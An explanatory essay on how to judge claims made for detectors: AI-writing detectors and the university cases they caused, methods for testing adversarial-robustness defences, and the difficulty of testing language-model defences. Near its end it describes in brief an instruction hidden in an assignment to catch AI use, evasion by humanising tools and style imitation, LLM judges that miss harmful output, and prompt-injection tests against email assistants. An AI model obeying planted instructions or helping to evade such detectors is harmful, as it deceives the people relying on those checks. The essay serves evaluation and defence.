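|---|---|
| Scanner for everyone, bag search for everyone | 0.42 × 0.5 = 21% |
| Scanner only | 42% |
| Scanner for everyone, bag search only after an alarm | 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.5 = 71% |

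The first row assumes that the scanner and the search fail independently. The argument for layers depends on searching every bag, but a school that does this gets none of the advertised savings in time and staff. Schools that buy a scanner to save time will normally search only after an alarm, as in the last row. The search then cannot catch anything the scanner missed, and a careless search misses some of what the scanner caught, so the two layers together do worse than an alarm that always led to a thorough search.

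Gmail's detection layers were not independent, because misidentifying a file's type made the next detector less likely to catch the file. Some users have only one layer, such as a firm whose only check wrongly labelled a backdoored model "clean".

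## When a detector accuses the innocent

When a weapons scanner raises a false alarm, a guard can usually settle the matter in a minute by searching the bag. No such search can show who wrote an essay, so a student wrongly flagged by a detector of machine-written text may have little to offer in her defence except old drafts and her word.

These detectors spread quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Turnitin, which already sold universities a plagiarism checker, added an AI detector in April 2023. The detector checked 38 million submissions in its first six weeks, according to Campus Technology's *Turnitin Says Its AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in Six Weeks* (2023). In the 2024/25 school year, 43% of US teachers of grades six to twelve said they used such tools, according to a poll quoted in The Independent's *Who loses when AI detection tools fail?*.

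### How the detectors score text

Many detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model can give every word a probability, based on the words before it. If the $n$ words of a text have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the text's perplexity is

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1} \times \frac{1}{p_2} \times \cdots \times \frac{1}{p_n}\right)^{1/n}$$

Low perplexity means the model gave most of the words a high probability. Machine-written text tends to have low perplexity because a language model writes by choosing probable words.

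Suppose the four words of a phrase have probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The perplexity is (2 × 2 × 4 × 4)^(1/4), or about 2.8. Replacing the last word with a rarer synonym with probability 0.01 raises the perplexity to 6.3. A detector that flags text with a perplexity below 4 would flag the first version and pass the second.

Paraphrasing and "humanising" tools make the wording less predictable throughout a text, which raises its perplexity. Someone writing carefully in a second language, with common words and familiar sentence patterns, lowers it. A detector that relies on predictability can therefore miss disguised machine text and flag an honest foreign student's work.

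According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors, GPTZero uses perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is, and "burstiness", which is how much that predictability varies across the text. Originality.ai and Pangram instead use classifiers trained on examples of human and machine writing.

Turnitin's score is the percentage of a document that the detector attributes to AI. Lecturers can easily misread a score of 84% as an 84% chance that the student cheated.

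### Workado's 98%

Workado, formerly called Content at Scale AI, advertised that its detector was more than 98% accurate on all types of text from language models. In April 2025 the FTC filed a complaint alleging that the claim was false, misleading or unsupported. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the model behind the detector had learned to classify only academic writing, but Workado's customers were submitting marketing content. Its accuracy on non-academic text was about 53%. This is another case of a detector failing on text that nobody had disguised.

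The director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau said that the product "did no better than a coin toss", but whether that's true depends on what the 53% measures. The press release describes it as the accuracy on general-purpose content, but the FTC's longer analysis describes it as the accuracy on non-academic text *generated by AI*, which would make it a true positive rate. A detector that catches 53% of machine-written text is far better than a coin toss if it flags only 1% of human text, but useless if it also flags 53% of human text. The case is good evidence that Workado overstated its detector's accuracy, but neither document gives a false positive rate, so it doesn't show how often the detector wrongly flagged human writing.

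Workado settled, and the FTC approved the final order in August 2025 by three votes to none. Workado can still sell the detector, but it may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. It must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and report on its compliance after one year and then annually for three more. The proposed order also required Workado to post a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim, and most of its terms were to last 20 years.

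### Turnitin's one per cent

Annie Chechitelli, Turnitin's chief product officer, wrote in *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities* that "if we say there's AI writing, we're very sure there is". She put the false positive rate at less than 1%.

Turnitin ran its detector on 800,000 papers that students had submitted before 2019, according to the University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool*, which summarises a Turnitin white paper from August 2023. Hardly any of these papers can have been machine-written, but the detector flagged 0.7% of them, meaning it gave them a score above 20%. On a separate set of about 7,000 documents, it caught 84.2% of the machine-written ones. Turnitin says it deliberately misses some AI writing to accuse fewer innocent people.

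This is a much better claim than Workado's, because it states a threshold and gives both error rates. Its main weakness is the age of the student papers. In *Heads we win, tails you lose*, Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) point out that students now read a great deal of machine-written text and may pick up its habits, so their prose may differ from that of students before 2019, though they don't show how large this effect is. Outsiders also had trouble checking the claim, at least in the early years. Turnitin declined to make its service available when Bloomberg Businessweek was testing detectors, according to Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?*.

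Even if Turnitin's rate is right, it produces many false flags at a university that checks every paper. Vanderbilt University had run about 75,000 papers through the detector in a year, and calculated that a 1% false positive rate would mean about 750 wrongly flagged papers. It switched the detector off in August 2023, as Do (2026) recounts in *AI detectors and the fairness gap*. At the white paper's rate of 0.7%, the number would be about 525. Both numbers are projections from Turnitin's own rates, not counts of actual cases, and they assume that people wrote all the papers.

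A detector's false positive rate is the share of human-written papers that it wrongly flags. *Academic writing has completely changed*, published by Canada's association of writing centres (CWCA/ACCR), instead took 1% of the 1.3 million submissions that Turnitin had rated as mostly AI-written in its detector's first weeks, and arrived at 13,000 falsely flagged papers. There were perhaps 37 million human-written papers, so a 1% rate would allow about 370,000 false flags.

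A student's risk of a false flag also grows with every essay. If she submits 40 during her degree, and each has an independent 0.7% chance of a false flag, she has about a one in four chance of at least one. The chances probably aren't independent, because she has the same habits of style each time. In that case fewer students get a false flag, but those who do tend to get several. The Independent reports that Ailsa Ostovitz, a 17-year-old from the Washington area, says she was falsely accused over three assignments in two classes in a single school year.

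### Writers working in a second language

In 2023 Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. On average the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written, and they were far more accurate on essays by US pupils. People still quote this result, but it describes detectors as they were in 2023, so it can't be used as the error rate of a current product.

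Turnitin included second-language writers' work in its detector's training data, according to the University of Melbourne. But CWCA/ACCR report that David Adamson, a Turnitin scientist, listed English-language learners and developing writers among those whose work the detector can wrongly flag as AI-written.

An overall false positive rate can't show how large the remaining gap between groups of writers is. Suppose 10% of the essays at a university come from second-language writers, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of those and 0.22% of the rest. The overall rate is 0.7%, the figure in Turnitin's white paper, yet second-language writers' essays are more than twenty times as likely to be wrongly flagged. These numbers are invented, but a university with many foreign students would need the real ones before relying on the average.

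In *The Algorithm on Trial*, a tutor at Melbourne told the student magazine Farrago that students who had learned to build English sentences in a highly structured way "tend to get flagged". This fits the way perplexity works. But the tutor usually could not tell which of the flagged students had used AI, so the remark can't establish that the flags were wrong.

### Newer tests

Some detectors have since done very well in independent tests. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested detectors on 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020 and on matching passages written by four language models. On medium and long passages, Pangram almost never mistook human text for AI text or the reverse. According to The Decoder's summary of the results, GPTZero and Originality.ai wrongly flagged at most about 1% of the longer human texts but did worse on very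 short ones. RoBERTa, an open-source detector trained on GPT-2 output, did no better than guessing on most types of text. BFI's research brief on the study, also titled *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), reports that open-source detection wrongly flagged up to 78% of human text.

Jabarian and Imas chose some of their thresholds using the same texts they tested the detectors on, which shows every detector at its best. Pangram's results held up when they set the thresholds in other ways. The paper had not been peer reviewed.

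Epoch AI used 495 passages by 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all written before ChatGPT. It then had three recent language models write passages on similar topics. It gave the models a plain request for some passages, and for others it supplied five passages by a particular author and told them to imitate the style.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plain AI passages missed | Imitations missed |
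|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 (11%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (4%) | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 (18%) |

If a detector's actual false positive rate were 1%, it would have less than a 1% chance of flagging none of 495 unrelated passages. The evidence is a little weaker than that because each author supplied five passages, so they weren't all unrelated. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives a rate of 0.004% on academic essays, or one in 25,000, and 495 passages are too few to confirm a rate that low.

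These results are evidence against the claim that AI detectors don't work, but neither test used student essays. Jabarian and Imas used reviews, blogs, news, novels and résumés, and Epoch's passages came from people who write for a living or publish research. Students are less practised, and many write in a second language. A 2025 study found that GPTZero flagged around 16% of human-written essays, according to Qazinform's *AI detectors wrongly flag human writing, raising concerns for universities*, which summarises an analysis in *Nature*. GPTZero's detector flagged none of Epoch's passages. The detector versions may have differed as well as the writers, so the comparison doesn't prove that students are at greater risk, but a university can't assume that Epoch's result applies to its own students.

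In the most recent test of Turnitin, Lucky Atamhenwan, an academic who also founded an AI company, gave the detector only 81 essays with varying amounts of AI text. Times Higher Education's *'Inconsistent' AI detection 'should prompt assessment rethink'* (2026) reports that it flagged none of the fully human ones. Even if all 81 had been human, a detector with a 3% false positive rate would have had about a one in twelve chance of flagging none. Turnitin's scores for mixed essays were often too high when 15% to 40% of the words came from AI, and consistently too low when 70% or more did. Turnitin replied that artificially mixed documents may not resemble real submissions.

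The detectors were weakest against evasion in most of these tests. Jabarian and Imas found that GPTZero and Originality.ai were vulnerable to a humanising tool called StealthGPT, while Pangram still caught most of the disguised text. Epoch's imitations needed no special tool, and on scientific subjects they got past every detector about a quarter of the time or more. A student could try the same thing by pasting in five of her old essays. Epoch did not test paraphrasing tools or editing by hand, so a determined cheat may escape detection more often than its miss rates suggest.

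Jabarian says in Chicago Booth Review's *Can You Catch AI-Written Reviews?* that detector companies' websites all claim about 99% success, and that a buyer has "no way to know" without running a comparison like his. Buyers therefore struggle to tell good detectors from bad ones, much like the used-car customers Akerlof described.

### Whether universities treated the score as one clue

When people complain about false positives, vendors reply that a score should never decide a case alone. Turnitin warns on its website that its detector "should not be used as the sole basis for adverse actions against a student". Many universities have adopted the same rule but have struggled to follow it.

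In its May 2024 guidance, *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases*, Australian Catholic University (ACU) told staff not to forward an allegation based on a detector's score alone. The university recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct that year, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents described in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025), a report for the Australian broadcaster ABC.

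Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called these figures "substantially overstated". She said investigators had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, including every case in which Turnitin's score was the only evidence, which they dismissed immediately. Her reply suggests that staff had been referring such cases although the guidance forbade it. ABC also obtained emails and documents indicating that ACU regularly relied on the Turnitin report alone. One paramedic student, whose Turnitin report attributed 84% of his essay to AI, asked for the other evidence against him. The university sent him a copy of the same essay without the highlighting.

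A nursing student called Madeleine waited six months before ACU cleared her. In the meantime her transcript was marked "results withheld" while she applied for graduate jobs, and she believes this contributed to her missing out on one. ACU stopped using the detector in March 2025, after finding it ineffective.

Nobody has published the number of innocent students among the 6,000. If the leaked total is right, investigators dismissed about 1,500 cases, but they may have dismissed some because they lacked evidence, even though the student had cheated. ACU (2024) reminded students that its rules also covered paraphrasing tools, translation tools and some features of the writing assistant Grammarly. A student who had never used a chatbot could therefore have broken the rules, and a flag on that student's essay was not necessarily a mistake by the detector.

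Melbourne's rule also requires evidence beyond the score. Farrago describes a student who faced an allegation four months after handing in an essay, based on a score above 50% and some inconsistent referencing. The hearing lasted about five minutes, and the student says an official conceded that the technology was unreliable. The university dropped the allegation a week later. It may have followed the letter of its rule, since the inconsistent referencing was a second piece of evidence. But that evidence was weak, because students made referencing mistakes long before ChatGPT.

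The tutor who spoke to Farrago gave a practical reason for this. Markers are paid for 30 minutes per essay, but properly investigating a suspicious one takes about two hours. The tutor thought Melbourne had introduced the detector to save money. Schools that bought weapons scanners to save staff time ended up with a similar shortage of human checking. The student union says staff training and policy reforms in 2025 have improved matters.

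#### The Adelphi judgment

Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, has autism and was in a support programme whose tutor helped him with an essay on world history. In November 2024 his professor ran the essay through Turnitin, which gave it a score of 100%, and reported him. The university found him responsible and sent him to a plagiarism workshop. His family learned that a second offence could mean expulsion and hired a lawyer.

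On 28 January 2026 a judge annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. The decision, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Nassau County Supreme Court, 2026), shows that staff had different ideas about who was deciding the case. The university notified Newby that the professor had found him responsible. The professor then emailed Newby that he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision, and encouraged him to contest the finding. The judge thought this email undermined the accusation. She also objected that Adelphi had not let Newby bring an adviser, had ignored results from two other detectors that rated the essay as human, and had given his appeal to the officer who issued the original finding.

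CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reported that the court found Newby had not used AI. The decision contains no such finding, and it doesn't rule on Turnitin's accuracy. According to Newsday, Adelphi defended the detector in court as "reliable, accurate" and argued that the professor also relied on his experience and the essay's content. Another university could lawfully punish a student on similar evidence if it followed its own procedures and gave a rational explanation.

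### Looking for more evidence after a flag

The rule against relying on the score alone helps only if the other evidence is reliable. Bassett and colleagues argue that it usually isn't, because staff who have seen a flag look for signs that confirm it. ACU's guidance, for example, listed a lack of typing errors as one sign of AI use. A student who writes plainly and carefully makes few typing errors and may also be more likely to get a high score, so the lack of errors adds very little to the evidence from the score.

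Comparing the essay with the student's earlier work has a similar problem. An honest student who has improved will look suspicious, and a student who cheated by having a chatbot imitate her old essays may pass both the detector and the comparison.

Bassett and colleagues also object to running the essay through several detectors, which they compare to consulting a group of phrenologists. Their objection goes too far, because Pangram and GPTZero passed all 19 human passages that Originality.ai wrongly flagged in Epoch's test. Checking with either one would have cleared every one of those writers. Agreement between detectors is weak evidence if they all make the same mistakes, but evidently they don't always do so. The objection would also discount the results from the two detectors that Newby's parents used to support his denial.

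Bassett and colleagues mainly conclude that a detector's score can't show that a student probably cheated, which is the standard of proof they think universities must meet. Turnitin's own figures would imply otherwise. In a survey that Do cites, 12% of British undergraduates said they had put AI-generated text straight into their work. If 12% of essays were machine-written, about 94% of Turnitin's flags would be right, given the error rates in its white paper. The objection is much stronger if it is about whether those rates hold for a particular class of students. Bassett and colleagues stress that a university can't check this from its own cases, because it never finds out for certain who wrote a disputed essay.

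Some evidence depends less on the detector's flag. Drafts and version histories show how an essay developed, and a student who wrote it can normally discuss it. Invented references are misconduct whether a person or a program invented them. But asking for drafts can easily turn into asking the student to prove her innocence. ACU's integrity officers asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories, a practice the university says it has ended.

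### Overstated accuracy, evasion and misuse

Better testing would have prevented only some of this harm. If Workado had first tested its detector on marketing copy, it could not honestly have advertised 98% accuracy. Customers who paid for that accuracy were misled, although the FTC's documents don't identify a writer who lost work because the detector was wrong.

Even if Turnitin's claim was true, students at ACU would still have suffered, because a false positive rate of 0.7% means that some innocent people will be flagged. The serious harm came when the university withheld results for months, sometimes with no evidence beyond the report. A more careful paper or white paper would not have stopped that misuse. Turnitin still bears some of the blame, because a lecturer who has read that the company is "very sure" has less reason to look for other evidence.

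The harm from untested evasion is less visible. It makes a larger share of the remaining accusations wrong, as in the earlier example of the university with 10,000 documents. Honest writers have also started to disguise their own work. Lauren Jager, a chemistry student at Idaho State University, heard that some universities planned to screen applications for PhD programmes. Several detectors rated her essays as almost entirely AI-generated, although she had written them herself. Qazinform reports that she rewrote her personal statement in a less polished style until the score fell, and that she later won a place at the University of Utah. No university accused her of anything, so a count of false accusations would not include her case.

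Marley Stevens, a student at the University of North Georgia, got a zero after a detector flagged her paper in October 2023. The Independent reports that she had used Grammarly, which the university recommended. She spent six months in hearings and appeals, and lost a scholarship because of the mark. The detector may have been wrong, or it may have picked up Grammarly's changes. If it picked up Grammarly's changes, the fault lies mainly with the university, which recommended a tool and then punished a student for using it.

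### Universities that gave up on detectors

A growing number of institutions have decided they can't use detectors safely. UCLA and UC San Diego dropped them in 2024, the University of Waterloo in September 2025 and Curtin University in January 2026, according to *Catching the wrong students*, published by the British higher-education think tank HEPI.

New South Wales changed its school assessment rules in September 2026 to make detection matter less. Schools in the Australian state may set only one take-home task per course towards the Higher School Certificate (HSC), the school-leaving qualification. The task may count for at most 15% of the school-based mark, or 7.5% of the total, Information Age reports. The limit applies first to pupils who begin their final year in late 2026, and courses built around a major work are exempt. In *Use of AI by students for the HSC*, the state's standards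 authority, NESA, also advises teachers to treat detection software as "only one input" if they use it at all, and mentions the concern about pupils who don't speak English as a first language.

Giving up on detectors also has drawbacks, because many students cheat. Timothy Paustian, a biology professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, once hid an instruction in an assignment telling any AI to mention the colour orange in the third paragraph. The instruction caught 60 of 350 students, according to The Straits Times' *Grappling with homework scams, US universities shun AI detectors*. An essay that mentions orange for no reason is much better evidence than a detector's score, because an honest student is unlikely to do that by chance. But newer models ignore such instructions, and careful students delete them. Paustian has largely stopped setting traditional written assignments in his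 lower-level classes, although he thinks writing is a great way for students to learn to think.

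## Checks that expose a weak claim

A university choosing a detector, or a reviewer reading about a new defence, can test the claims made for it before anyone relies on them. The checks range from a few minutes' reading of the paper to weeks of work by several skilled people.

### Reading the paper

The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues includes sanity tests that need only the numbers reported in the paper being checked. A larger perturbation budget can't hurt an attacker, because she doesn't have to use all of it. Accuracy under attack should therefore fall as the budget grows, until it reaches the level of random guessing. An attacker with no limit should succeed every time, since she can replace the picture with one of something else.

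Suppose a paper on a task with ten equally common classes reports these results:

| Budget, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 0 | 91% |
| 0.03 | 64% |
| 0.1 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 52% |

Accuracy rises when the attacker's budget increases from 0.1 to 0.2, even though the larger budget allows all the same changes. At 0.5, the attacker can turn every picture grey, so the true accuracy can't exceed 10%. This means that on at least 42% of the pictures, the attack missed a change that works. The reader still can't tell what the true accuracy is at 0.03, but no longer has a good reason to believe the 64%.

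These tests catch plainly broken attacks but can miss weak ones. For example, an attack that fades every picture towards grey would reduce accuracy to chance at a budget of 0.5, as a working attack should. At a budget of 0.03, it would only lower the contrast slightly and would fool hardly any classifier.

Readers can do similar arithmetic on detectors. For a detector of adversarial examples, they can halve the perturbation budget and compare the claim with the best known classifier at that smaller budget, as Tramèr did. For Neural Cleanse, they could have tried the anomaly index formula with two labels. The guide also suggests plotting a ROC curve for defences that reject suspicious inputs, which shows the true and false positive rates at every threshold.

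Carlini and colleagues warn against using their checklist mechanically. They call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient", because some of the strongest defences of the time didn't meet all of them and a useless defence could probably meet every one.

### Running the code

A reader with the authors' code and trained model can double the number of attack steps and see whether accuracy falls further. She can also try random changes, and the guide suggests a few hundred thousand of them on about a hundred pictures. If random changes fool the model where the authors' attack failed, the attack needs more work.

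*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) points out that an attack's success rate doesn't show why a defence holds. An evaluator can investigate this by switching off parts of the defence. If the defence's strength is supposed to come from random choices, the attack should succeed once she holds those choices constant. If it still fails, the attack is probably faulty.

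These checks are quick only when the authors have released everything. According to the guide, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defences as testing them.

### Standard attack suites

A reader can also run AutoAttack, a ready-made suite of four attacks that Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. Two of the attacks follow the gradient and set their step sizes automatically. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the model's answer, and the fourth makes random changes without using gradients. An image counts as safe only if all four attacks fail. The settings are the same for every defence, so authors can't weaken the test by choosing them badly.

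Testing a defence with different kinds of attack can expose weaknesses that a single attack misses. One defence that Zimmermann and colleagues examined kept 32% accuracy under its authors' own attack, 8% under one of AutoAttack's gradient methods, and 0.7% under the method that searches for the smallest input change that causes a misclassification.

AutoAttack remains the standard tool of RobustBench, a public benchmark of defences, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) links AutoAttack's popularity to the advice in the 2019 guide. But a standard suite shows only the minimum damage an attacker can do. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) built other suites automatically and ran them, without adapting them, on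 45 leading RobustBench defences. They beat the best published evaluation in 29 cases.

AutoAttack also wasn't built for some kinds of defence. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes models with extra "dummy" classes that absorb altered pictures. AutoAttack alters a picture until the model gives any answer except the right one, and a dummy class is the easiest to reach. The attack stops there, but landing in a dummy class does the defender no harm, so the defence looks more robust than it is.

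Authors can also run AutoAttack while designing a defence and adjust the design until the score looks good. The suite then becomes a little like a static test set because, although it computes new alterations for each model, the authors know in advance how it will search for them.

### Planting an error for the attack to find

Zimmermann and colleagues' method tests the attack instead of the defence. They plant an adversarial example in a modified copy of the defended model and see whether the authors' attack finds it. For each test picture:

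1. Make many slightly altered copies, well inside the perturbation budget, and at least one copy that uses the whole budget.
2. Keep the defended network except for its last layer. Train a new last layer to answer "0" for the original and the slightly altered copies, and "1" for the copy at the edge of the budget.
3. Run the authors' attack on this new model, starting from the original picture. It succeeds if it finds any change within the budget that produces a "1".
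4. Make about the same number of random guesses, for comparison.

The copy at the edge is built to be an adversarial example, so if the attack fails, the problem must be in the attack. To pass, the attack must succeed on at least 95% of the pictures.

The earlier classifier that rounds its input to one decimal is a simple example. The input is 0.43 and the budget is 0.1. Copies between 0.42 and 0.44 all round to 0.4, but a copy at 0.53 rounds to 0.5, so the new last step answers "1" when the rounded input is 0.5. An attack that follows the gradient stays at 0.43 and never succeeds, even though a single random guess succeeds 40% of the time. An author who had offered that attack as evidence for the defence would have to redo the evaluation.

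The original attacks on eleven of thirteen published defences failed the test. One of these attacks scored only 4%. Zimmermann and colleagues found in its code that part of the network kept changing while the attack ran. After they fixed this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 100% and the defence's accuracy fell from 60% to about 1%.

Detectors need two versions of the test. In the first, the planted example must change the classifier's answer without being flagged by the detector. An attack that doesn't account for the detector might still pass this version, because the detector rarely flags anything in the modified problem. The second version therefore requires the attack to find a planted example that the detector *does* flag. The original attack on one detector didn't account for it at all and scored 26% and 63% on the two versions. An attack that did account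 for the detector reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack tried to change whatever answer the model gave, even when that answer was wrong, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test couldn't expose this flaw because the modified model makes no mistakes on the original pictures. In the other, the test was so easy that random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. If random guessing then does nearly as well, passing is only weak evidence that the evaluation is sound.

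Failing the test isn't conclusive either. Four of the stronger attacks that had broken these defences also failed it, so an attack can refute a claim without being the best possible.

A user of a backdoor detector could test it by training a model for her own task, planting a backdoor in the model and running the detector on it. The test would cover only the kinds of backdoor she thought to plant, but it would have been enough to reveal the problem with two labels.

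### Mathematical certificates

A certificate is a proof that no change to an input within a certain distance will alter the model's answer. It holds against every attack within that distance, including ones that nobody has invented. Some methods calculate the possible range of every neuron's output, layer by layer, which takes a lot of memory and restricts the design of the model. A cheaper method, randomised smoothing, works with almost any model. The defender adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes the most common answer. The guaranteed distance is

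$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the amount of noise, $p_1$ is a cautious estimate of the share of copies that get the most common answer, and $p_2$ is a cautious estimate for the runner-up. $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a share into a number of standard deviations. The guarantee holds with high probability, because the shares come from a sample.

Suppose the noise is 0.25 and the shares are 90% and 10%. Then $r$ is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.32. This is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, so an attacker who changes them all equally can move each by only 0.32/√3072, or about 0.6% of the brightness scale, and stay within the guaranteed area. Many of the attacks described earlier could change each number by about 3%. A reader who sees "certified to a distance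 of 0.32" could easily think that the guarantee covers those attacks.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness doesn't yet provide security and may even harm it. One of their reasons is a mismatch between the certified distance and the attacker's. Another is that a certificate doesn't show whether the answer is right. If an attacker has already altered a stop sign so that the model reads "speed limit", the model may well certify "speed limit". A model that gives the same answer to everything would certify that answer for every picture. An attacker who can see the certificates also learns which changes are too small to work, and this can make her search easier.

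The 2019 guide also notes that a robustness proof covers only the particular test pictures it was calculated for, whose correct labels the researchers know. A user can calculate a certificate for each new picture, but she doesn't know its correct label, so she can't tell whether the certified answer is right.

Cullen and colleagues worry most that people will hear "guarantee" and drop other precautions. They accept that a partial improvement is still an improvement, but think certificates are still likely to produce "security theater". This is a prediction about users, and they don't describe a firm that made this mistake. Authors could reduce the risk by stating the certified distance in units a buyer understands, such as a percentage of the brightness scale.

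### Checks by other people

Artefact review relies on volunteers, who run the authors' code to see whether it reproduces the paper's results. This would probably catch missing components like Sabre's, but it wouldn't catch a weak attack, because those results can be reproduced too. A reviewer who gets the same 60% has confirmed the number but doesn't know whether a better attack would lower it.

A registered evaluation plan commits the authors to their datasets, models and threshold before they see any results. They couldn't then test Metasift on two datasets and report only the one where it works. If a conference accepted papers based on the plan, a researcher who broke her own defence could still publish. But nobody can fully specify an adaptive attack in advance, because the attacker learns from each failure. The plan could instead set the amount of effort, such as two people for three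 weeks, and require the authors to publish whatever those people find.

Outside attackers have no attachment to the defence they are testing. Nasr and colleagues held an online contest in which more than 500 people attacked defences for language models. On a selected set of tasks, the participants together succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison favours the humans because hundreds of them tried and only one had to succeed, but a real defence may also face hundreds of attackers.

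Nasr and colleagues recommend giving attackers who test a defence its full details. One of the defences they tested relied on a step that attackers weren't supposed to know about. Their automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of that step and 95% of the time with it. A vendor who withheld the details would have made the defence look stronger, although most attacks would still have succeeded.

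AI systems may eventually make it easier for outsiders to attack a defence. The benchmark *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) gives a language model the paper describing a defence, its code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images to attack. The defences average 85.8% accuracy when they aren't under attack, and the benchmark measures how far the model can lower that figure, with no limit on time or cost. A conference could run a similar system on every submission. But a failed attack would be weak evidence that a defence works unless the organisers knew how often the system breaks defences that are known to be weak.

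The law can also require a seller to hold evidence for its claims, as the FTC's order against Workado does. Both that order and the one against Evolv came after customers had bought the products. Evolv's tests must follow methods accepted in its profession, so the requirement is only as strict as the profession's standards. If researchers accept static test sets, a firm under a similar order could presumably comply by using one.

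### Why language models are harder to test

Several of these checks don't carry over to language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that security problems in this area are harder to define, to solve and to evaluate than the older ones. (Carlini and Tramèr are co-authors, so this isn't an independent view.)

"Harmful" text has no formal definition, whereas an image classifier's answer is either right or wrong. Attacks on text usually have no perturbation budget either, because a user can type anything. Readers therefore can't check whether accuracy falls as the budget grows, and the usual kind of certificate, which guarantees robustness within a set distance of an input, doesn't apply. No automated attack on text is as reliable as AutoAttack is on images, because automated attacks on text still do worse than people.

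Measuring the result is also difficult because researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and that judge makes mistakes. Suppose an attacker gets 100 harmful answers from a model, and the judge labels 80 of them harmful. If the defence is a filter built on the same model as the judge, it will block those 80. The other 20 get through, but the judge labels them harmless, so the paper reports an attack success rate of zero. Some judges instead overstate attack success by counting every answer that isn't a refusal, even a harmless one.

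A defence that refuses every request can look perfect, so researchers have to show that the model is still useful. One test can't cover everything people use language models for. If a company owns the model and updates it without notice, other researchers may not be able to repeat the test.

Rando and colleagues discuss the view that this difficulty is a sign of progress, because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. They also consider the argument that newer models are noticeably harder to attack. They think this may be true of typical attacks, but say models have improved little against the worst ones. For scientific work, they recommend narrower, precisely defined problems. This would make some of the easy checks possible again, although a firm that deploys a chatbot would still face users who can type anything.

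### Whether adaptive testing is becoming the norm

In research on adversarial examples, nearly every author was trying an adaptive attack by 2020, and AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, is still widely used in 2026. Running a strong standard suite is a good habit, but it isn't the same as designing an attack for a particular defence. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* notes that designing one takes a lot of manual work each time, which would explain why authors prefer the suite.

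Language-model researchers no longer routinely used adaptive testing by October 2025, when Nasr and colleagues published a paper they hoped would raise the standard. Its authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so people at those companies evidently accept the argument, but this doesn't show how the companies test their own defences. There seems to be no count of language-model papers from 2026 to show whether practice has changed.

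### What a failed attack is worth

Testing a defence is useful even though no finite number of tests can prove it secure. Some failed attacks are much better evidence of security than others, and the active test roughly measures the difference.

An attack's failure to find an adversarial example is strong evidence that none exists only if the attack finds most planted examples. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a picture has an adversarial example within the budget. If the attack finds only 4% of planted examples, its failure on this picture should lower her estimate to 49%. If it finds 99% of them, its failure should lower her estimate to 1%. These figures assume that real adversarial examples are as easy to find as planted ones, which may be wrong, and they cover only changes within the budget.

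Buyers make decisions on incomplete evidence all the time. They need to know what the testers tried, and how hard.

### A one-page evaluation report

Results can depend heavily on the test set-up. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, found that careful comparisons of intrusion detectors disagree about which method is best. In one, random forests (collections of decision trees) scored 99.9% and two kinds of neural network scored 98%, while in others neural networks came first. Le thinks differences in test design most likely explain the disagreement, and advises researchers to state which population a result covers and when it would not hold.

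Gatepost is an invented detector that reads a firm's incoming email and holds back messages containing instructions aimed at its AI assistant. A report on it might fit on one page:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Claim | Version 2.3 detects such instructions in English and German emails of up to 2,000 words, excluding attachments |
| Attacker | An outsider who can send any number of emails but can't alter the detector or the assistant |
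| Threshold | 0.82, fixed on 20,000 emails from January to March, before testing began |
| Settings varied | Four firms, two languages and three AI assistants, with new emails from April to June |
| Innocent emails held back | English: 60 of 30,000 (0.2%). German: 60 of 10,000 (0.6%) |
| Known attacks caught | 1,940 of 2,000 (97%) |
| Attackers who see only whether an email gets through | Ten people for three days each achieved 31 of 100 goals, such as making the assistant forward a private file |
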